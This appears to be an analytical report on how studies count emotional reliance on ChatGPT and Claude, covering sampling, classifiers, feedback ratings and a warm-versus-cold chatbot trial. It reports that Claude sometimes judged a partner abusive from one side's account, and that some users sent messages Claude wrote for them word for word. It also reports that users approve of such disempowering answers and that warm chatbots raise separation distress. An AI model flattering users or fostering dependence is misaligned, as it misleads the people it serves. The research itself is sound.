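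A company can act on the heavy-use result without knowing why heavy users are lonelier, for example by suggesting a break or asking how they are doing. But it needs to know why to predict what effect the suggestion will have. If ChatGPT is making people lonelier, less use should help. If they are lonely for other reasons and ChatGPT gives them some comfort, limiting their use might leave them worse off. The differences between people in the trial were also small, so time spent on ChatGPT would by itself be a poor way to identify individuals who need help.

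Fang and colleagues found that participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more social attraction to it, were more dependent on it and had more problematic use. In the first version, people with a stronger tendency towards emotional attachment also tended to be lonelier at the end. The researchers did not assign any of these characteristics, and trust in particular could be a result of dependence as well as a cause.

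The results are least informative about the people who cause most concern. The participants were adults. As AI Frontiers notes, ChatGPT is a general assistant that OpenAI did not tune for emotional support, so companion products might have quite different effects. Fang told AI Frontiers that she would like to follow up with more vulnerable people, and suggested screening in advance for severe loneliness or depression. Such a trial could include enough of these people to show whether a chatbot affects them differently. An average across 981 mostly light users could hide that difference.

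## Anthropic's counts of emotional conversations with Claude

Usage logs should contain some of the very heavy users who were missing from the ChatGPT trial, because the logs include people who would never volunteer for a month-long trial. But a company may still miss these users if it counts conversations instead of people, as Anthropic did for its best-known figure, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are affective.

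### How Anthropic reached 2.9%

Anthropic randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations held on Free and Pro accounts between 6 and 18 April 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, labelled the conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as a translation or a short story, and the analysts removed them. The same model then sorted the remaining conversations by type.

| Type | What it covers | What it leaves out |
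|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal advice | Guidance on relationships, communication and social skills | Writing comforting messages for other people |
| Coaching | Personal growth and wellbeing, without a clinical problem | Business advice, sports coaching and technical tasks |
| Psychotherapy or counselling | Help with distress, harmful patterns of thought or behaviour, and personal problems | Work about therapy, such as case summaries or advertisements |
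| Companionship | Friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection with Claude or a character it plays | Nothing specific |
| Romantic roleplay | Acting out affection or love, such as dating | Nothing specific |
| Sexual roleplay | Detailed descriptions of sexual acts | Mere mentions of kissing, hugs or romantic interest |

The analysts kept conversations with at least one of these labels. They dropped roleplay with fewer than four user messages, since short exchanges are often requests for a story. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample. The original sample includes translations and stories, so the share would be higher among conversations in which people used Claude as a conversational partner.

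Most of the 2.9% of conversations counted as emotional were about advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, or at most about 22,000 in the sample. Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic says reflects its training of Claude to discourage such exchanges. In every type except sexual roleplay, most conversations were also labelled as interpersonal advice, so people seeking companionship were usually also asking for advice about another person.

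### How reliable the labels are

Three human raters practised on 11 conversations, resolved their disagreements, and then labelled 100 conversations independently. Their labels agreed with Claude's 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation and 93.9% of the time on whether it was content creation. With only 100 conversations, the 84.3% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. It also combines all the types, so it doesn't measure how well Claude recognises companionship, the type closest to emotional reliance.

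Some of the errors inflate the count. The counselling conversations included some in which therapists used Claude for clinical paperwork, which the definition excludes. One group of companionship conversations was about difficulties in romantic relationships, and Anthropic thinks it may belong under interpersonal advice.

To check whether its types had missed emotional conversations, Anthropic separately asked Claude whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of those Claude labelled significant, 86% already had an affective type. The rest often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or the analysis of poems, which Anthropic had deliberately excluded. Including them would have raised the 2.9% figure by at most about half a percentage point.

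Counting conversations rather than time probably matters more than these errors. A two-message question about an awkward text and an evening-long discussion of childhood trauma each count as one conversation. If affective conversations are longer than average, they take up more than 2.9% of the time people spend with Claude. Anthropic also noticed that longer counselling and coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

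### Why a more positive tone says little about wellbeing

Anthropic also examined whether people sounded better or worse as they talked. For affective conversations with at least six user messages, excluding roleplay, a model rated the tone of the user's first three and last three messages on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, the tone became slightly more positive. The most common result was no change, and few people ended up sounding much better or much worse than when they started.

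Anthropic warns that the score measures language within a single conversation, not lasting emotional benefit. People tend to begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in calmer words, which would raise the score even if they felt no better. People who found the conversation upsetting may also have left before their sixth message.

The result is also limited because the instructions for rating tone tell the model to ignore the subject and consider only how the user expresses feeling. The prompt includes "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example to rate as positive. A person who moved from panic to calm acceptance of suicide would therefore count as an improvement. Such cases are presumably rare, but they show why the score can't be used to measure safety.

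Feeling better at the end of each conversation might also encourage people to come back more often. Anthropic says it has not yet studied whether positive conversations lead to emotional dependency. It found that Claude resisted or refused something in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually to prevent harm. It raises the concern that users might get used to a degree of acceptance that other people rarely offer.

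### Repeat users in a sparse sample

Anthropic concludes in its appendix that a small number of "power users" who have emotional conversations very often do not drive its results, including the 2.9% figure. No type of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample, though Anthropic adds that such users may exist.

The conclusion depends on how much of each person's activity the sample captured. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 200, someone who had 100 affective conversations in those 13 days, about eight a day, would contribute half a conversation on average. Most people like this would not appear in the sample. Most of those who did would appear once, just like someone who had asked Claude for advice a single time.

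If *p* is the sampling rate and *n* is the number of affective conversations a person had, the chance that the person appears is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

and the average number of conversations shown by those who do appear is

$$\frac{np}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

For a person with 100 affective conversations, the results are as follows.

| Hypothetical sampling rate | Chance of appearing | Average number shown by those who appear |
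|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 10.0 |
| 1 in 50 | 87% | 2.31 |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 1.27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.05 |

An average of 1.15 can therefore be consistent with a lot of heavy use. For example, everyone who had affective conversations might have had either one or 100 of them. At a sampling rate of 1 in 200, an average of 1.15 would then mean that the people with 100 conversations produced 62% of all affective conversations, while making up fewer than 2% of these users. They would also produce about 62% of the conversations in a random sample, so they would dominate the results even though the average would not show it. At a rate of 1 in 10, the same average would mean that they produced only about 14%.

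Anthropic published the size and dates of its sample, but not the sampling rate or the total number of conversations needed to calculate it. Without either, readers can't tell whether the 1.15 figure is strong evidence against concentrated use or almost no evidence. The figure does show that no handful of accounts supplied a large part of the sample, so the percentages don't depend on a few people's conversations.

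Sampling people and counting all their conversations would answer the question directly, but Anthropic did not do this or examine extreme patterns of use. It has since allowed outside researchers to query the same analysis tool. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. Each study drew a new random sample, and the programme does not yet support research that follows people over time.

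### Signs of attachment and reliance

In a later study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependence in 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Their main subject was "disempowerment", by which they mean that a person comes away with false beliefs, makes judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. They also rated four conditions that might make this more likely, including attachment to Claude and reliance on it.

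Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations such as routine coding, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from none to severe. Anthropic gives approximate rates in its summary of the study.

| Level | Attachment | Share of conversations | Reliance | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Enjoys talking to Claude, perhaps as a friend, with an independent sense of self-worth | 1 in 150 | Checks with Claude out of habit or feels uneasy without it, but copes | 1 in 150 |
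| Moderate | Has a strong emotional need for Claude or prefers it to people for support | 1 in 450 to 500 | Has difficulty managing without Claude and is distressed when it is unavailable | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | Ties identity or self-worth to Claude, for example as a romantic partner | 1 in 1,200 | Says they cannot function without Claude, or refuses all other help | 1 in 2,500 |

Sharma and colleagues analysed 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, about 1 in 360, and 3,850 with moderate or severe reliance, about 1 in 390. The two groups can overlap, so adding them could count some conversations twice.

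These ratings are closer to emotional reliance than the 2.9% is, because they concern how the person relates to Claude rather than what the conversation is about. Someone who describes a painful divorce but treats Claude as a useful tool scores none for attachment. When rating reliance, the model is instructed to consider what happens when Claude is unavailable, and not to treat long or frequent conversations alone as signs of dependence. But the scale also covers practical dependence, as with one group of users who asked Claude about nearly every decision, including whether to shower or eat first.

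The model rated each conversation separately, so it could detect a habit only if the user mentioned it. The ratings probably miss many people whose dependence shows mainly in how often they return. They also can't show whether the severe attachment in 1 in 1,200 conversations comes from a few people who talk to Claude constantly or from many more who rarely do.

To test Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on the study's seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The model matched the labeller's level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But a rater who answered "mild" every time would also be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". Agreement was relatively high for attachment and reliance. However, mild cases are about three times as common as moderate ones, so even occasional confusion between the two levels could noticeably change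 the moderate rate. In a separate test, the initial screening removed 9% of the conversations that should have received a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the four conditions.

In conversations with moderate or severe reliance, most users seemed to have some support from other people, but Claude filled gaps in it. About a quarter seemed to have no working support, either because they had none or because they had rejected it. Users with moderate or severe attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, though romantic relationships were also common. Nearly all were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had created.

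These details come from a model's descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic warns that its tool's descriptions can overstate problems, partly because the prompt slightly favours descriptions that clearly state harmful behaviour. The descriptions are better evidence that these patterns exist than of how common or serious the patterns are.

### Distress and relationship advice

About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute mental health crisis or immediate danger. That is roughly 5,000 conversations in one week's sample, many more than showed severe attachment or reliance.

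Distress is nevertheless a poor indicator of dependence. Sharma and colleagues analysed 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, about eight times as many as with moderate or severe reliance. At most about 12% of the vulnerable conversations could therefore have shown that degree of reliance, even if every reliant user was also vulnerable. In the great majority, someone brought serious trouble to Claude but showed no clear signs that they couldn't manage without Claude.

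Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, at about 8% in the paper and about 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate for software development was below 1%. In the worst relationship conversations, Claude called a partner abusive or narcissistic after hearing one side, or wrote messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

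This measures risky advice, and the person receiving it may not depend on Claude at all. However, the potential for disempowerment was generally more common in conversations with stronger signs of attachment or reliance. A dependent user may be more likely to accept a bad judgment, or a user who already defers to Claude may be more likely to grow attached to it. The study can't separate these explanations because it analyzed each conversation only once.

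### Why users approve of risky conversations

Claude users can rate a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied their scales to more than 500,000 conversations rated this way. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than the average for all rated conversations. Anthropic notes that people who give ratings may not resemble other users. The comparison also can't show whether the same person would have preferred a more cautious answer.

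Approval was lower than average when there were signs in the conversation that the user had gone on to act against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

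A company that trains a chatbot to earn approval at the end of a conversation may therefore reward answers that some users later regret. The finding also weakens any argument that emotional conversations must be harmless because people like them. But it concerns beliefs, judgments and actions, and Sharma and colleagues did not report whether attached or reliant users gave higher ratings.

### The rise in user feedback

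In the rated conversations, potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest increase around June 2025. Signs of vulnerability also rose considerably, and signs of attachment and reliance rose more modestly. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers couldn't check whether a random sample showed the same increases.

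The increase may reflect a change in who gives feedback. Suppose that in one month 90 people rate a conversation because of a coding problem and 10 because of a personal crisis. If better models reduce the first group to 40, the share of crises doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the same number of people are in crisis. Software development's share of the rated conversations did fall. The proportion of thumbs up also rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, which suggests that either the raters or their reasons for rating had changed.

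A change in which subjects people discussed can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, including personal relationships and mental health. But the people who gave feedback on those subjects may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the release alone doesn't explain it well.

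User feedback also overrepresents such conversations. By November 2025, about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability, compared with about 1.8% of a random sample from December. The trend is a good reason for Anthropic to repeat its measurements on random samples, but it doesn't establish that dependence on Claude is growing.

### Why 6% and 2.9% can both be right

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of conversations sought personal advice. The sample began as one million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Of these, 37,657 sought guidance, which is 5.9% of the filtered sample and 3.8% of the original million.

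The two studies counted different things, so their figures don't show that emotional use of Claude doubled in a year. The 2026 study counted conversations in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. This definition includes people who ask whether to pay off a credit card or save the money, though they may have no emotional need. It leaves out some affective conversations, such as when someone tells Claude about a lonely evening without asking for advice. Guidance about relationships, the part closest to the 2025 definition, made up only about 0.7% of the filtered sample.

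The studies counted repeat users differently, which could also change the result. In the 2025 study, a person with 20 conversations in the sample counted 20 times, while the 2026 filter was meant to count each person once. Suppose one person has nine conversations about code and another has one about whether to leave her husband. Requests for guidance make up one in ten conversations, but one in two if the analysts keep only one conversation from each person. If people who sought guidance used Claude more than programmers did, the filter would lower the share instead.

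Even after this filtering, 6% is not the percentage of people who ask Claude for guidance, because someone who does so in one conversation out of ten will usually appear in the sample through one of the other nine.

The filter also shows that a random sample can include many repeat users, since more than a third of the million conversations came from people already in the sample. This doesn't reveal the sampling rate of the 2025 study, which covered a different period and reported its average only by type of affective conversation.

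Finally, nearly a year passed between the two samples. New users may have brought different needs, and existing users may have come to trust Claude with more personal questions. Anthropic also changed the model that assigned the labels, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the difference could come from the labelling. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether affective use has grown. To find out, Anthropic could apply its 2025 questions to a new random sample, using the same model for both years. Comparisons with ChatGPT are harder still, because OpenAI's 1.9% is a share of messages and its 0.15% is a share of weekly users.

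## ChatGPT counted by message topic and by weekly user

The 1.9% comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages into 24 topics. (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later gave their four-country study the same main title.) The team, made up of OpenAI's economic researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, wanted to know what people use ChatGPT for at work and at home. Their figures are good for comparing emotional messages with writing or coding, but the researchers didn't set out to detect emotional reliance.

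### How the researchers sampled and labelled messages

Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled more than 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and picked one message at random from each. After software removed identifying details, a language model assigned each message the single topic that best fitted it, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

According to the United Nations University (UNU), the sample leaves out business and education accounts, under-18s and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI has since continued the count in a public data series called Signals. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says Signals also excludes deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and people who opted out of model training. People have more reason to delete a conversation about an affair than one about a spreadsheet, so excluding deleted conversations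 probably lowers the share of emotional use. Excluding business accounts raises that share.

The researchers picked one message per conversation, so a short conversation counts as much as a long one, as it does in Anthropic's 2.9% figure for Claude. Suppose 98 of 100 conversations are practical, with 10 messages each, and two are emotional, with 40 each. Picking one message from each conversation gives an emotional share of 2%, but 80 of the 1,060 messages, or 7.5%, are emotional. For Signals, OpenAI samples messages directly, and it acknowledges that this changes some of the shares.

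### From messages to people

ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. At that volume, the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection come to about 342 million a week, and the 0.4% about games and role-play come to about 72 million.

The number of people who sent these 342 million messages depends on how many each person sent. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time.

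| Messages about relationships or reflection, per person per week | People needed to send 342 million | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 million | 49% |
| 10 | 34 million | 5% |
| 100 | 3.4 million | 0.5% |

The share of messages on this topic that Chatterji and colleagues report fits all three rows. In the first row, half of all users occasionally mention their private lives, which would be unremarkable. In the last, a small group talks to ChatGPT about their private lives all week.

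Surveys count people instead of messages, and their figures look much larger. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress had done so. A large share of users is compatible with a small share of messages. If a third of ChatGPT's users each sent an average number of messages, and about one in 18 of their messages concerned relationships or feelings, those on relationships or feelings would make up 1.9% of all messages. This doesn't confirm either figure, because the survey covers other chatbots and a different range of subjects.

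### What one topic per message leaves out

OpenAI has published the labelling model's instructions, which include sample messages for each topic. The instructions define the category for relationships and personal reflection narrowly, but it still includes some messages with little emotional weight.

| What the user writes | Topic |
|---|---|
| A wife is angry, and the user doesn't know what to do | Relationships and personal reflection |
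| What to do for a tenth wedding anniversary | Relationships and personal reflection |
| A request for help writing a letter to the user's father | Personal writing or communication |
| A request for tips on reducing stress | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| The user had a great day and asks how the chatbot's day was | Greetings and chitchat |
| A request that ChatGPT be the user's girlfriend | Games and role-play |
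| A question about whether ChatGPT has feelings | Asking about the model |

A single evening with a chatbot companion could produce messages under most of these topics, so the 0.4% for games and role-play is a poor measure of romantic use. It includes word games and fantasy adventures, which have nothing to do with romance, and it leaves out later messages in a romantic conversation if they read like small talk. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* presents the figure alongside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the proportion of people using ChatGPT for "parasocial relationships" was very small. Altman may well be right, but the figure can't establish that because it is a share of conversations and he was talking about a share of people.

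The topic label also doesn't record why someone sent a message. A woman who has moved to a city where she knows nobody might ask ChatGPT for a recipe every evening, report how the last one turned out and ask what to cook tomorrow. She may mainly want company, but her messages would probably be labeled "cooking and recipes", which Chatterji and colleagues group under "seeking information". Giving each message several topics would help only if she mentioned that she was lonely.

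People often mention personal matters while asking for something else. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same 24 topics to their donated conversations, and one of them also read 400 conversations in which users mostly expressed themselves. They report that purely emotional conversations were rare among these 400. Nearly all contained a request, usually about what the user had disclosed. For example, a user in Nigeria asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. If each message can have only one topic, this request must be classified as either practical or personal.

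Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also grouped the conversations by similarity instead of by preset topic. In Brazil, self-reflection and emotional conversations formed one of the five largest groups, with 5.5% of conversations. No such group reached the top 15 in India, Nigeria or Pakistan, a difference that a global average can hide.

Even perfect labels for emotional content might miss some of what affects loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that two weeks without AI made people less lonely, although most of them had used it mainly for productivity.

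The topic labels are also uncertain. According to a critique on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, the researchers checked them against human judgement on only 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The human raters agreed only moderately about topics, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If 1.9% of the 149 conversations were about relationships and reflection, the check included about three of them, which is too few to tell how often the model recognises this topic.

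### The ranking that put therapy first

A few months before the working paper appeared, a widely circulated ranking gave a very different picture. In a 2025 report featured in *Harvard Business Review*, Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI, followed by organising one's life and then finding purpose. Therapy and companionship had ranked second the year before, behind generating ideas, according to IP CloseUp's *Harvard Business Review Research Finds the Top Use of Gen A.I* (2025).

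Deming replied that Zao-Sanders's ranking came from posts on online forums such as Reddit and Quora, not from chatbot messages, and that the corresponding category made up only 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's data. Zao-Sanders had been open about the source. In *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, Belshaw quotes the report's description of itself as a "curation of public discourse, sourced primarily from Reddit forums", but complains that it gave no methodology.

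Deming is right about how often people use ChatGPT for this purpose. People post on forums about what surprises or moves them, so someone whose chatbot helped them through a bereavement may write about it at length, while hardly anyone posts about asking ChatGPT to shorten an email. Forum posts also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place for each post.

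Which use ranks first also depends on how the list's compiler groups the uses. Zao-Sanders combined therapy and companionship into one entry but listed drafting emails and generating ideas separately. A single entry for all kinds of writing could have ranked first instead.

The ranking can still be informative despite the working paper's findings. Zao-Sanders covered generative AI as a whole, and forum users may have been describing companion apps, which the ChatGPT data exclude. Forum posts can also show which uses matter most to people. A man might send ChatGPT 500 messages about software in a month and five about whether to leave his marriage, and remember only the five. The ranking can show that some people greatly value chatbots for emotional support, and the posts may explain why, but the ranking can't show how many people do or what share of use this represents.

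The *Harvard Business Review* list for 2026 again put therapy and companionship first, with relationship advice seventh. That ranking is consistent with OpenAI's message counts if the list reflects what people talk about.

### Newer counts of topics

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) now covers messages up to September 2026, but the company releases only broad groups of topics, which can't be used to update the 1.9%. Relationships and reflection are grouped with small talk and role-play under self-expression, so a rise in that group could come from any of them. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest group, at 28.1% of requests. It includes self-care and tips for reducing stress, so it probably contains some emotional use as well.

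In November 2026, the *New York Times* reported on a document that an OpenAI employee had shared with the newspaper, according to Faisal (2026), *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. The document says that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. That is roughly 7% of all conversations, more than three times the 1.9% figure.

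Emotional use may have grown enough in little more than a year to explain the gap between 1.9% and 15%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that between a user's first three active months and last three, the share of conversations in which they mainly expressed themselves rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points. But the gap could also come from different ways of counting. If a conversation counts as seeking life advice whenever any part of it does, the share will be higher than the share of individual messages on that topic. "Life advice" may also include messages that Chatterji and colleagues would have put under personal writing or self-care, such as a request to draft a reply to an ex-partner. OpenAI has not published the document, so the 15% is best read as a sign that 1.9% understates how often personal problems come up.

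### OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment

OpenAI came closer to measuring emotional reliance in October 2025, when it released estimates of how many users showed signs of mental health emergencies, suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of unhealthy attachment in an estimated 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages.

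OpenAI's strict definition distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A user who enjoys talking to ChatGPT every day and calls it a friend shouldn't count on that basis alone. But OpenAI describes the flagged users only as showing signs of "potentially heightened" attachment, which is weaker than established harm, and it hasn't published the question it uses its classifier to answer.

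Dataconomy (2025) puts the number of weekly users at the time at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is more than 1.2 million people. The same announcement gives 0.15% for users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are separate estimates that happen to match, and they can't simply be added because some people show signs of both.

If the 0.15% of weekly users who show signs of attachment sent an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages would show those signs, since such messages make up 0.03% of the total. If they sent five times the average, it would be one in 25. Unless these users use ChatGPT much less than other people, even a classifier designed to find attachment does not flag most of their messages.

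A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same 1.2 million people were flagged every week, the yearly total would also be 1.2 million. If half of them were replaced by new people each week, the total would exceed 30 million, though many of them would have shown signs only briefly. OpenAI did not report how many people it flagged repeatedly.

The company also estimated that an update to ChatGPT had reduced undesirable responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. The estimate covers only what the chatbot wrote, so it doesn't show that fewer people were reliant.

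OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of the share. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but does not estimate how many show heightened attachment. At the old rate, 1.35 million of 900 million users would. The rate may have changed because both the chatbot and its users have changed.

### False alarms and missed users

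OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. When few users are reliant, a small error rate can distort their count, as it can with rare conversations. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 100,000 users are reliant. A classifier correctly flags 80 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 70 people, so it counts about 150 reliant users instead of 100.

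| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly reliant | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not reliant | 70 | 99,830 | 99,900 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

The classifier classifies more than 99.9% of people correctly, but nearly half of the 150 people it flags are not reliant. The measured share is 0.15%, and the true share is 0.10%. If the false alarm rate doubled to 0.14%, still only about one person in 700, the measured share would rise to 0.22% and most flagged users would be false alarms.

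The opposite error could make the measured share too low. If *p* is the true share of reliant users, *s* the proportion of them that the classifier catches and *a* the false alarm rate among everyone else, then

$$\text{measured share} = s\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

If the true share of reliant users were 0.5%, a classifier that caught only 30% of them and raised no false alarms would also give a figure of 0.15%. At 800 million weekly users, the true number would then be 4 million people instead of 1.2 million. OpenAI has not published its classifier's detection rate or false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low. The company says it accepts some false positives to catch a useful proportion of real cases.

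False alarms are easier to measure than missed cases. Reviewers could examine a few hundred flagged accounts and count the mistakes. But in the example, only about one in 5,000 unflagged users is reliant, so reviewers would have to examine about 5,000 of those accounts, on average, to find one missed person.

Counting only users who show signs of reliance in more than one week would remove some false alarms, such as a person who wrote one despairing message after a bad date. It would still count a novelist who spends months writing love letters in a character's voice, and it would miss more of the people who are reliant but rarely say so.

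The harm from these errors depends on what OpenAI does with the result. A wrongly flagged user loses little if ChatGPT suggests a break, but the harm is greater if the company contacts someone else. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the user might need support. A mistaken notification could embarrass the user and needlessly worry a friend or relative.

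## The UK trial of warm and cold chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner makes users attached, which even a perfect count of attached users couldn't show. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), randomly assigned warmer or colder chatbots to 2,028 adults in a sample that matched the UK census.

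Participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. 89% completed the study, compared with 39% of recruits in the four-week ChatGPT trial, so dropout is a much smaller concern here. The researchers assigned three things at random.

| What varied | Conditions | People in each |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | Five strengths, from very cold to very warm | About 400 |
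| Topic | Emotional and personal matters, or UK policy | About 1,000 |
| Memory | Summaries of the person's earlier conversations, or none | About 1,000 |

Participants chose from a list of 25 subjects. Those with emotional topics could talk about their health, career or relationships. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for a policy.

Another 1,506 people from the same pool were randomly assigned in the same three ways but had a single session. They then had no contact with the chatbot for a month before a follow-up survey.

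Unlike in the ChatGPT trial, participants couldn't choose how long to talk. Everyone had roughly the same amount of conversation. On average, participants rated about 19 of their 20 sessions.

### Earlier use of chatbots for company

Before the trial began, 33% of the 2,028 participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, among those who had used AI this way, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT and only 5% a dedicated companion. Fewer than 2% of all participants had therefore used a dedicated companion for these purposes.

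The 33% is a share of users, so it is consistent with Anthropic's 2.9%, which is a share of conversations. Emotional reliance is more likely among the 4% who sought company or support every day. People who sign up for a month of chatbot conversations may be keener on AI than most, which would make both the 33% and the 4% too high for the country as a whole.

Younger people were more likely to have used AI for company, and people who used AI heavily for any purpose were about 11 times as likely. Emotional use seems to develop partly from ordinary use, which would explain why so few people had sought out a companion app.

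The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular chatbot users turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support. The figure comes from a separate survey of 2,000 UK adults in December 2025. It is similar to the 33% but doesn't confirm it, because it excludes people who rarely or never use chatbots and includes asking for help with decisions.

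### How the researchers set the warmth

While a language model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Each layer of the model changes these numbers before the model produces the next word. Shifting them in a particular direction can change the style of the output in a consistent way, and researchers call such a direction a steering vector. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the steering vector, the altered activations are

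$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The multiplier λ sets the strength. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 the software adds one full copy of the vector, and at −1 it subtracts one. Kirk and colleagues used −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

To train the vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of example conversations, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. Adding the vector makes the model's replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. A warm reply might contain jokes, simulated feelings, claims of lived experience, or signs that the chatbot is invested in the user. The underlying model was Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and modify.

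A written instruction to be friendly would have been hard for the researchers to adjust precisely, and a participant could have undone it by asking the chatbot to be less familiar.

In a preliminary study, 297 people judged the model's output at different strengths (λ). Perceived relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with λ, while coherence stayed about the same. If the strongest setting had garbled the model's sentences, people might have disliked it for that reason rather than for its warmth.

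Most of the results below compare the two settings that made the chatbot warmer than normal with the two that made it colder than normal, and leave out the unaltered model. A company that only made an ordinary chatbot less warm should therefore expect smaller effects.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two normally go together, but in addiction wanting can persist as liking fades, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy much. Kirk and colleagues asked whether a warm chatbot could produce a mild version of this pattern.

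The trial measured liking by having participants rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was after every conversation. It measured wanting mainly by a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", termed separation distress in the study. At the end, participants also reported how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in the future.

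| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Engagingness | 7.4 points higher |
| Likeability | 5.4 points higher |
| Helpfulness | No clear difference |
| Separation distress | 6.0 points higher |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher |
| Reliance on the chatbot for problems and advice | 2.7 points higher |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 points higher |
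| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |

All but the last are averages over the month, during which the warm models' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold chatbots. People didn't come to dislike the warm models, whose ratings fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over the month.

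To train chatbots, developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, usually after a short exchange. Warmth has its greatest advantage then, so these ratings would overstate how much people value a warm manner after a month.

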